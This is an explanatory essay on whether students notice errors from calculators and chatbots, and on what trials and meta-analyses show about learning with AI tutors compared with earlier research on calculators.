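| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 61% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% |

Four in five students accepted 60, even though it takes very little arithmetic to see that it is wrong. Since 4 minus 2 is 2, the answer has to end in 2.

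LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they retyped the problem or entered the correct answer despite the display. This measure misses students who had doubts but entered the displayed number without retyping the problem, though it includes those who retyped it and then accepted the displayed answer. Students whose calculators worked properly almost never retyped these problems, so retyping was probably a sign of doubt. When the program asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students who had used the calculator with 15 percent errors said they had been suspicious of it, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen the larger errors.

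Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to be suspicious in all three of LaCour's studies. Putting the problem in everyday terms also helped when the errors were large. Half of the students had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 would be in 1994, and an answer of 114 looks much stranger as a grandmother's age than as the result of a subtraction. In the first study, some students had to wait four seconds for each answer, which might have encouraged them to estimate it first, but they were no more suspicious than the others. In the third study, 122 students had a chance to win a $5 gift card for doing well. They scored about half a standard deviation higher on the numeracy questions than earlier students, so they were probably trying harder, but they were no better at catching the calculator's errors.

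The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* defends the students by arguing that nothing was at stake and nobody has time to question every tool they use. Assuming that a calculator works is reasonable, but people also make typing mistakes, and someone who types 1,934 instead of 1,942 will get 60 from a working calculator. A student who accepted 60 in the experiment would probably accept it after a typing mistake too. The experiment was harsher in one respect, because retyping a problem normally corrects a slip, but this calculator repeated its error and gave careful students a reason to doubt themselves.

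### Checking 38 × 52

Suppose a calculator shows 38 × 52 = 2,476. A student can check this by rounding 38 up to 40 and 52 down to 50, which gives 2,000. The two changes roughly cancel out, so the real answer should be close to 2,000, and 2,476 is much too big. The correct answer is 1,976.

A student who isn't sure how far off the rounding could be can use a stricter check. 38 × 52 must be less than 40 × 52, which is 2,080, so 2,476 is impossible. The last-digit check that rules out 60 in LaCour's experiment doesn't help here, because 8 × 2 is 16 and both 1,976 and 2,476 end in 6.

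The student needs to know that 4 × 5 is 20, how to handle the zeros, and roughly how much rounding changes a product, but not the full written method for long multiplication. However, rounding finds only large errors. If the display had shown 1,946, it would have seemed right because it is close to the estimate of 2,000.

Estimating isn't necessarily easier than calculating, either. Hanson and Hogan (2000), in *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, asked 77 students for quick estimates. Most could estimate sums and differences of whole numbers, but they did badly when estimating the results of multiplying or dividing decimals or subtracting fractions. They were better at working out exact answers than at estimating them. This may be why so few of LaCour's students objected to 3.45 as the answer to 0.5 × 0.9, even though half of a number less than one can't be more than three.

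### Errors from chatbots

In a similar study with AI, Tiffany Li of the Stevens Institute of Technology and her colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics, programmed it to make particular factual errors, and recruited 177 college students and adult learners. Most participants struggled to detect the errors even though they had reading materials and the internet (Li, Song and colleagues, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it. They still had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025).

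Most participants whose chatbot made errors were probably misled by them, though some may have noticed an error and not bothered to report it. This group got only 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for participants whose chatbot made none. The researchers did not fully randomise the groups, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

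Participants who knew less about statistics had a bigger drop in accuracy. Li found that some people checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This often works for an expert, but a beginner who knows nothing about the topic will never notice a conflict, and one with a mistaken idea may think a correct reply is wrong. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

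High-school seniors did somewhat better on a different task. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave them maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions.

Some people also accept an AI system's wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly alone. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment by Capraro and colleagues, who deliberately chose a model that usually got their questions wrong. People who could consult it answered 9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27 percent for people without AI.

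In a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, the students were also more likely to follow incorrect advice than to reject it and find the right answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) counts 13 attempts in which they followed incorrect advice and nine in which they rejected it and answered correctly. It also counts 46 in which they ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong, and takes the gap between 46 and 13 as evidence that they did not over-rely on AI. But ChatGPT was usually right, so the students had fewer chances to follow incorrect advice than to ignore correct advice.

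Bad advice doesn't always stop people from learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. Three groups got AI feedback that was always accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a fourth group got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got no feedback. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems, and Steinbach and colleagues think they learned because they noticed the errors and had to work things out. Learners who knew more to begin with were better at recognising wrong feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, possibly because errors are easier to notice when a tutor is always wrong.

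In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues also found that faulty explanations did less damage than one might expect. People who read them learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, though less than people who read correct explanations. The most likely reason for the difference from Li's results is that a maths learner can test an explanation by working through the problem, whereas Li's participants received wrong facts about ideas that were new to many of them.

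Planted errors are also far more common than errors in a good AI tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for tutoring, or about one in 720. Students using general chatbots seem to run into more errors. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84 percent of the students surveyed had received incorrect or confusing answers, and 35 percent said they had relied on output they didn't fully understand. A lower error rate reduces harm, but students who rarely see an error also have very little reason to check the tutor's messages.

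### Why a fluent explanation can hide an error

A calculator shows only a number, while a chatbot can also give reasons for it. A chatbot might explain 38 × 52 by splitting 52 into 50 and 2, then write that 38 × 50 is 2,400 and 38 × 2 is 76, which makes 2,476. The method is correct, and the only mistake is the first product, which should be 1,900. A pupil who reads this to see whether the method makes sense will find that it does, and may well not check the arithmetic.

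Rounding would still expose this error because the explanation ends in a number, but many explanations don't. A chatbot might tell a statistics student that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3 percent chance that a drug has no effect. It actually means that if the drug had no effect, there would be a 3 percent chance of a result at least this extreme. Both statements sound like something from a textbook, and a beginner can't use a rough estimate to tell which is right.

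*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI feedback on statistics exams. Some mistakes were easy to spot, such as marking an answer of €0.30 wrong because the model answer was 30 cents, or bringing birds and fish into a question about dogs and cats. Others were convincingly worded but wrong explanations, which could leave students with false ideas they had no reason to question.

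Beginners are also poor judges of how much an explanation has helped them. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment with people who knew little about the subject, participants rated explanations as more effective than seeing only the correct answer, but did not reliably learn more from them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research that found explanations can make people trust an answer whether or not it is right. Links to sources, by contrast, made people more willing to accept correct suggestions and less willing to accept incorrect ones.

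Even when students catch a mistake, they may not become warier. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a computing student got the meaning of a piece of code backwards, and an AI tutor accepted the description. The student realised this only after seeing the tutor's model answers, and blamed the tutor's error on the AI not remembering a lot. Students in the study usually explained away or played down a tutor's mistakes, and they were just as forgiving of human tutors.

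### Which remedies worked

Reys's participants accepted wrong calculator answers even though they had already made good estimates. Estimating first therefore helps people catch calculator errors only if they trust their estimates over the machine. The equivalent with AI is to attempt the problem before asking. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people did this, but they measured how much people learned, not whether they caught errors.

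In the experiment by Capraro and colleagues, paying people for correct answers raised their accuracy with AI from 9 to 16 percent, still well below the 27 percent that people achieved without AI.

Warnings have done little so far. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) studied 252 seventh graders in Tokyo who were learning algebra from a program whose tutor is a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some of them read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. Those pupils asked him for about 45 percent more hints than the others did, and made as many errors. Maddox's hints were always correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the warning would help pupils catch a bad one.

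Puppart and Aru tried a longer warning, a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Students who read it followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who hadn't and, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, ignored more of the correct ones. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports a similar problem in experiments by Peters and Scharlau, in which people classified images using increasingly unreliable AI advice. Urging them to be sceptical tended to make them perform worse, and general distrust isn't much use to people who can't tell which answers are wrong.

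Changing how the chatbot writes may be more promising. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter replies made it easier for learners to detect faulty logic. Learners also adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A chatbot that sounds unsure about everything doesn't help learners decide which answers to check.

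The best result came from a workshop in a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) spent two hours teaching pupils aged 13 to 15 how chatbots work and fail. The pupils also practised judging real answers and asking better questions. Two days later, they and a comparison group, 116 pupils in all, solved science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. Among pupils who used the incomplete questions, those from the workshop asked a follow-up 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

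Their final scores improved much less, to 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for the other pupils, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Pupils took this aided test two days after the workshop. The researchers had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Still, practice with actual answers seems a more plausible way to teach checking than a page of advice.

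Practice may not help if the AI does the checking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged fake items more accurately with a chatbot's help, but over four weeks they got worse at detecting fakes on their own.

Li suggests building up students' knowledge first and keeping chatbots away from them when they first meet a concept. They could use one later, for example to prepare for a test. Similarly, John Saxon wanted students to learn arithmetic before they used calculators. Li's experiment did not compare teaching before chatbot use with the reverse, but the participants who knew least lost the most when the chatbot was wrong, which is a good reason to try building knowledge first.

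## Do students who learn with AI do better once it is taken away?

Sometimes they do, mainly when teachers added AI to ordinary lessons or when students asked it to explain things. Students who let AI do their exercises tend to score higher than other students while they have it, but no better, or worse, once it is taken away. Most of the trials lasted only hours or weeks, and some of the most widely quoted averages have turned out to be unreliable.

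### Practising maths with GPT-4

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports on four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, then the students practised on a set of problems and sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

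The researchers assigned the groups by class, and only the practice differed between them. One group had the textbook and their course notes, as usual. A second group also had laptops with a general chatbot, and a third had laptops with an AI tutor.

Both systems had the same chat window and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers gave the general chatbot the practice problem and asked it to help the student as a tutor would. For the AI tutor, they added the correct solution, the mistakes that teachers expected students to make, and advice on how to respond to those mistakes. They also told it to give hints but not the answer.

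| Compared with students who had only textbook and notes | General chatbot | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice problems (aided) | 48% higher, or +0.48 SD | 127% higher, or +1.26 SD |
| Exam (unaided) | 17% lower, or −0.19 SD | no clear difference, −0.01 SD |

The percentages look large partly because the problems were hard. Students who had practised without AI averaged only 32 percent on the exam, so a drop of 17 percent means the chatbot group averaged about 27 percent. That would put the average chatbot student at the 42nd percentile of the group without AI. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points out of 100.

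The chatbot was often wrong, but its errors probably don't explain most of the loss. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that when the researchers asked the chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If these errors had caused most of the loss, students' scores should have fallen most on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, and there were only weak signs of this. The researchers estimate that students would have lost about 3.5 points even with a chatbot that made no mistakes, compared with 5.4 points overall, though the smaller figure could be due to chance.

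Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a "crutch". The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" If they're right, better models won't solve the problem. A student who copied GPT-4's answers in 2023 got many of them wrong and might have noticed that something wasn't working. A student who copies from a current model will get nearly all the practice problems right, so they won't get that warning before the exam.

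The AI tutor avoided the harm, presumably because it made students do some of the work instead of just giving them the answer. Students with the tutor scored about 65 percent on the practice problems, more than twice as much as students with textbooks, but they did no better than the textbook group on the exam, when they worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the tutor was very effective.

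The students who used AI also overestimated how much it had helped them. Those who used the general chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. The weakest students, who had caught up somewhat during practice, fell behind again on the exam.

The laptops probably weren't to blame, since the students with the AI tutor had them too. The main limitation is that each exam came straight after the practice. The trial covered about 15 percent of a semester's mathematics, but the exams didn't measure how much of it the students remembered in June.

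### Larger gains at Harvard and in Nigeria

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard got a very different result in a trial they ran the same autumn and published in 2025. They compared an AI tutor with a physics class in which students worked through problems together with help from instructors, a method that usually beats lectures. Each of the 194 undergraduates learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in class. Half used the tutor in the first week and half in the second, so the researchers could compare each student's two results. On tests after each lesson, students gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, an advantage of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. Most also finished with the tutor in less time than the class took.

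The Harvard tutor produced large gains and the Turkish one none, although the designers of both had given them written solutions and told them not to reveal everything at once. One reason may be that the Harvard students were learning new material from the tutor, while those in Turkey used it only to practice what a teacher had just taught them. Harvard undergraduates may also be unusually good at teaching themselves. And a student at home can spend 20 minutes on a step they don't understand, which isn't possible in class. Some of the gain may therefore have come from working at one's own pace, which a good textbook with worked solutions also allows.

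The trial covered only two lessons and tested students right after each, so it can't show how much of the advantage would have remained by the final exam, after students had time to forget.

In 2024, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone evaluated an after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students learned English with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers supervised the sessions, an important difference from a student using a chatbot alone at home. After six weeks, students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a written test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. On the English questions alone, the effect was 0.23 standard deviations.

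The team described the gains as equal to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling. This probably reflects how little students there learn in an ordinary year as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect. The comparison group had no after-school programme, so the 0.23 includes whatever students would have gained from six weeks of extra English with a teacher and no AI. That is the right comparison for a ministry choosing between this programme and nothing, but it doesn't show whether the money would be better spent on chatbots or on more teaching.

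### School trials in 2026

The evidence has since grown quickly from a small base. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review from March, covered more than 800 papers, only 20 of which gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of those 20 tested student use of AI in American schools. By November, when Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review, the collection had grown to 1,686 papers, 52 of which (about 3 percent) gave strong evidence. Five of the new strong papers involved American school students.

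Three of the new trials were large, lasted a reasonable time or both:

| Where | Students | What the AI group did | What the comparison group did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 SD in maths |
| United States | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | Practised maths on a computer platform with an AI tutor | Used the same platform without the tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
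| Taiwan | 770 in high school | Used an AI tutor for five months of Python, with practice problems chosen to suit each student | Used the same tutor, with problems in a fixed order | +0.15 SD on an unaided certification test |

The result from Sierra Leone is encouraging. An effect of 0.26 would move an average pupil ahead of about 60 percent of the comparison group, and eight weeks is long enough that novelty can't explain the whole gain. But the pupils also worked in pairs, with goals set by their teachers and class discussions afterwards. As in the English calculator project, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the technology rather than the new lessons around it. Google helped run the trial of its own product. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more than the others.

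The American trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, is the hardest test of the three because its comparison group already had good practice software, so the AI tutor could add only hints and explanations. According to Walker and colleagues, the tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions, and they learned no more overall. Reading explanations leaves pupils less time to practise, a drawback that enthusiasts rarely mention.

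Oreopoulos and colleagues also required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, the AI tutor did help on one type of question that pupils had practised, but not on the wider test. A likely reason is that the rule gave pupils a motive to understand the tutor's hints rather than just read them.

The Taiwanese trial shows that choosing the right next problem for each student made a modest difference, with beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gaining most. Teachers have long tried to do this, and a program can do it without writing anything to the student. Because every student had the same tutor, the trial doesn't show whether AI tutors work, although people may well cite it as if it did.

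A trial can also compare AI with a human tutor, which is a stricter test. In the British classrooms where reviewers checked LearnLM's messages for errors, 165 students aged 13 to 15 had maths tutoring by chat over seven weeks. Some received messages drafted by the AI and approved by a human tutor, while others chatted only with a human tutor. The first group did at least as well overall and did better on new topics. The result is impressive, but the students never used the AI without an expert reading every message. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that a human tutor's involvement appears to be a key factor in whether such programmes work.

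On the whole, AI looks most effective when the comparison group gets little help. Students who used AI did better than students with no programme in Nigeria and students with ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone, but adding AI to good practice software in the United States did not improve results overall. The Harvard study is the exception, as it had a strong comparison group and found the largest effect of all.

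### Does it matter whether AI gives the answer?

After the Turkish trial, many people concluded that general chatbots harm learning and AI tutors that hold back answers don't. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells such tools, warns that general chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking. More recent trials complicate this distinction between chatbots and tutors.

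Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some with traditional resources. The AI group scored higher on a knowledge test straight afterwards and again a week later. Students who mainly asked AI for explanations kept more of this gain than those who mainly had it draft the essay. The students who relied on AI for drafting wrote better essays while they had it, but their advantage disappeared when they had to write one alone. This fits the idea that AI helps students learn when it explains things but not when it does the work for them. However, students chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

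Other students learned less with a general chatbot. Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT did worse than those who had used other sources. They had also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they may have learned less simply because they studied less. That is still a drawback of using a chatbot, since students use it largely to save time. But a student who used AI and still put in the 5.8 hours might have learned just as much.

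In England, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more, yet they preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Note-taking makes pupils put the text into their own words. The chatbot did no obvious harm when they also took notes, only when they used it instead.

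Walker and colleagues also describe a trial by Cao and colleagues that goes against the usual advice. Among 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The result may differ from the Turkish one because Cao's students received the answer as feedback on a task, whereas the Turkish students could ask for it before trying anything. If so, whether the student tries first matters more than whether AI gives the answer, much as with the third graders who read multiplication answers from a calculator.

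But direct tests of that idea have been disappointing so far. When Singh and colleagues made some graduate students write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's, the hints improved but the students' later test scores were not clearly better. With 97 students in three groups, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

The content of the help also matters, and hints about the problem probably help more than general advice about how to study. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) found that maths learners who got hints written by ChatGPT gained 17 percent, while those who got no help gained less than 2 percent. Learners who got hints written by human tutors had gains in between, and the difference from the ChatGPT group was small enough to be due to chance. In German schools, Fütterer and colleagues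 added prompts about motivation and study strategies to a chatbot, and pupils learned no more than with the standard version.

In March, Fesler and colleagues thought tools designed for teaching were more promising than general ones. By November, Walker and colleagues had concluded that such tools "are not inherently more effective". The Turkish trial is still good evidence that a well-prepared tutor can prevent harm, but a school can learn very little from the label "AI tutor" on a product.

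### What happens when nobody is watching

In most trials, researchers decide when students use AI, and a supervisor is often in the room. Students who do homework alone make that decision themselves, without supervision. Rismanchian and colleagues studied them indirectly, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program that American students use from fifth grade to college. Some of its problems are text that a student can easily paste into a chatbot, while others involve graphs that were harder to enter.

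After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25 percent for text problems relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 70 percent right would instead get about 64 percent.

The study draws on 3.2 million interactions with the program, and its great advantage is that the students were behaving as they normally do. But it was not an experiment, and nobody observed the students using ChatGPT. A general decline in reading could also have hurt students' performance on text problems more than on graph problems, though it wouldn't easily explain why they were finishing the text problems faster. FutureEd reports that Rismanchian worries about the same "cognitive surrender" in writing and science, which can't be tested with these records.

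If the finding is right, trials of AI tutors may make AI in education as a whole look better than it is. A school can give a pupil a tutor that withholds answers, but the pupil can still open a general chatbot in another window. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to make sure students didn't do this.

### When the teacher uses AI

AI can also affect students when only their teachers use it. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish school experiment, later led a trial of AI for teachers. Barshay (2026) describes it in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, an article for the Hechinger Report. The trial involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey in the spring of 2025. For ten weeks, a randomly chosen group of teachers had a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum.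 They used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

Students whose teachers used AI found lessons less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, though the decline in motivation was modest. The researchers had not told the students that their teachers were using AI. Average scores on external exams, which students took without AI, did not change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

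Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI's output as a first draft while weaker ones hand it out unchanged. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials. The loss among weaker teachers' students comes from one subgroup, so it should carry less weight than the overall average, like the result for fourth graders in the calculator studies.

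The comparison teachers taught as usual in 2025 and could use any other AI tool, so the trial compares a purpose-built assistant with whatever tools, if any, those teachers chose. If many of them were already using ChatGPT, the effect of teaching with AI rather than without it could be larger than the trial suggests.

Earlier research had made teachers' use of AI look safer. In a ten-week trial in England with 259 science teachers, those given ChatGPT and a guide to using it saved about 25 minutes a week on preparation, and reviewers saw no drop in the quality of their lesson plans. But the trial did not measure what the pupils learned. Sungu's results suggest that it should have, since pupils can be bored by a lesson even when reviewers approve of the plan.

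AI can help weaker teachers. In an American trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 school students, a program called Tutor CoPilot suggested what tutors might say next. Walker and colleagues report that students mastered more topics as a result, and that students of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained the most. These tutors got expert advice as they taught but still had to decide what to say, whereas the Turkish teachers mostly got finished materials.

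### Why one famous average disappeared

Because trials have had different results, an average across many of them would be useful. The most widely cited average comes from Wang and Fan, who reported in 2025 that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. If that were true, an average student with ChatGPT would outperform 81 percent of students without it, and few other educational interventions would have nearly as large an effect.

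Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) report in *LLAMA LIMA* that six days after Wang and Fan's article was published, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data. They found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were probably missing, but few people noticed the reanalysis. The journal's editors retracted the article on 22 April 2026, almost a year after it appeared, because discrepancies in the analysis had undermined their confidence in its conclusions.

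The problem extends beyond one article. In 2026, P. E. O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) covers a review that called the recent favourable meta-analyses fatally flawed. A school leader who read in 2025 that research had proved the benefits of ChatGPT may well have been reading about one of these meta-analyses.

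### The living meta-analysis

*LLAMA LIMA* is a better guide, at least for mathematics. It is a living meta-analysis, whose authors add new studies and correct mistakes every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, combines 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect on mathematics performance is 0.52, with a 95 percent chance, given the authors' assumptions, that the true average lies between 0.32 and 0.72. An effect of that size would put the average student who had AI at about the 70th percentile of those who didn't.

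The effects vary widely around that average, so a school that adopts an AI system can't count on getting 0.52. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that true effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of 0.42. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one study in nine would have a true effect below zero, and a similar share would have one above 1.

Some of this variation seems to depend on the teacher. The average effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, 0.09 when it replaced the teacher, and 0.21 when neither group had a teacher. The 0.09 is very uncertain because it comes from only four studies. The pattern fits the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but not the one at Harvard, where students did better with an AI tutor in place of the class.

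Effects were also smaller when students worked individually (0.41) than in groups (1.08). However, researchers who arrange group work probably change other things about the lesson too, and the meta-analysis can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of working in groups. Systems modified for teaching did no better on average (0.51) than unmodified ones (0.54). That is another reason to doubt that special AI tutors are always better, though the two sets of studies also differ in their students and tests.

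Seventeen of the 37 studies did not assign students or classes at random. The average effect was 0.54 in those studies, 0.35 in the 12 that randomised individual students, and 0.70 in the eight that randomised whole classes or schools. This is too little evidence to say that better designs give smaller effects.

A bigger concern is the size of the studies, which averaged about 160 participants. The American trial by Oreopoulos had more students than all 37 combined, so it can't be among them. That trial found no overall gain, so including it would lower the average effect, though by less than its size suggests, because this kind of analysis limits how much weight any one study can get.

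Publication bias may also have raised the figure. Strohmaier and colleagues found weak evidence against such bias, and their adjusted estimate is 0.50, but its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72. Other researchers have found much larger corrections. Boolzen and colleagues estimated only 0.076 across science, technology, engineering and mathematics after adjusting for missing studies. Strohmaier and colleagues give Bartoš's corrected figure for ChatGPT across all subjects as 0.37, yet the title of Bartoš's paper says there is "no evidence" of an effect. Both can be true if the interval around 0.37 includes zero.

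Hembree's calculator collection, which was mostly dissertations, was probably better protected from this problem. *LLAMA LIMA* leaves dissertations out.

### Faults old and new

The AI studies share several weaknesses with the calculator studies, including their short length. Fesler and colleagues note that much of the research takes place in constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment. Only three of the 37 studies in *LLAMA LIMA* tested students after a delay, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last over longer periods. Calculator researchers also lacked this evidence in 2003, after three decades of trials.

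Novelty could also inflate the results, since a pupil who has never used a chatbot in class may work harder for a few lessons. If novelty explained most of the effect, the effect should shrink as students spend more time with AI. Strohmaier and colleagues found that it grew, from 0.39 for one hour of use, by 0.14 with each doubling of time. This is only partly reassuring, because four hours of use can still fit into a single week, while AI is still new to students, and the longer studies may have been better in other ways.

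The most serious shared fault is mixing tests taken with AI and tests taken without it. *LLAMA LIMA* compares studies on 13 characteristics, but whether students could use AI during the test is not one of them. In the Turkish trial, counting the aided practice scores as learning would give gains of 0.48 and 1.26, while counting the unaided exam scores would give −0.19 and −0.01. There is little excuse for mixing the two kinds of test now, since Hembree separated them in 1984.

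A newer problem is that AI models change before researchers can publish. Old calculator trials stayed relevant because a calculator from 1975 gave the same answer to 38 × 52 as one from 1985. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems right in 2023, but students had far better models by the time the study appeared in PNAS. In *LLAMA LIMA*, 28 of the 37 studies used technology from 2024 or earlier.

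This could bias the results in either direction. A better model gives fewer wrong explanations, but it also makes it easier for students to avoid doing their homework. So far, meta-analysts have not found a clear trend. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies of ChatGPT using GPT-3.5 and those using GPT-4, both now obsolete, even though GPT-4 was much better at reasoning.

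"AI" is also a much vaguer treatment than "calculator". O'Neill objects to testing whether ChatGPT improves learning as though it were one method of teaching. One class may ask a chatbot to mark their proofs while another asks the same chatbot to write them, and the average of their results describes neither class. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, draws much the same conclusion from a review of recent research, in which some uses looked more promising than others and nearly all came with caveats.

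Some of the studies may not be real, so Strohmaier and colleagues now check for nonexistent references and statistically implausible data, and they exclude studies whose authors can't explain these problems. For the November version, they removed one paper because it used another team's data without acknowledgment. They also removed a study whose comparison group they had coded wrongly. After these and other changes, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

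The last difficulty will get worse, because a trial needs a comparison group without AI and such groups are becoming hard to find. Sungu's comparison teachers already had other tools, and a student assigned to a textbook in 2026 can ask a chatbot about it at home. Calculator researchers lost their calculator-free comparison groups in much the same way, before anyone had run the long trial that critics were asking for.

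## How far can the calculator record predict the effects of AI?

People who find the history of calculators reassuring usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. People feared that calculators would destroy children's skill at mathematics.
2. The skill survived.
3. AI is a similar kind of tool.
4. So skill will survive AI as well.

The fears about calculators that researchers managed to test mostly turned out to be wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about AI. But the calculator record is a useful guide to AI only if AI shares whatever made calculators fairly harmless, and the argument's three premises are all weaker than they seem.

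### What people feared and what survived

Some critics were wrong to expect that children would be helpless as soon as the battery ran out. But nobody properly tested John Saxon's narrower prediction about children who used calculators before they had learned arithmetic, so the history doesn't show whether he was also wrong.

The claim that skill survived rests largely on trials that lasted a school year or less. Besides being short, these trials compared two groups of children at the same time, so they couldn't detect a decline that both groups shared. Suppose schools halved the time they spent on long division because everyone now owned a calculator. Children who used calculators in class and children who didn't would both be worse at long division than their parents had been, and a trial would find no difference between them. To detect the decline, researchers would have to give the same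 paper test to children of the same age every few years for decades. They would still have to work out how much of any change came from calculators rather than from new curricula or different teachers.

The trials therefore don't show how far mental and written arithmetic declined. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics from the University of Cape Town, states that "mental arithmetic did suffer" but gives no figures, and also accepts that the feared collapse of competence never came. Both could be true if people became slower at sums but still understood numbers, which is probably roughly what happened. Whether skill survived then depends on which skill is meant, and people who make the reassuring argument rarely specify.

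The opinion piece in Scientific American is a good example of this vagueness. It argues that high school students now use and understand graphing calculators and computers better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago. That may well be true, but it is about what students can do with the machine, so someone who worries about what they can do without it could agree.

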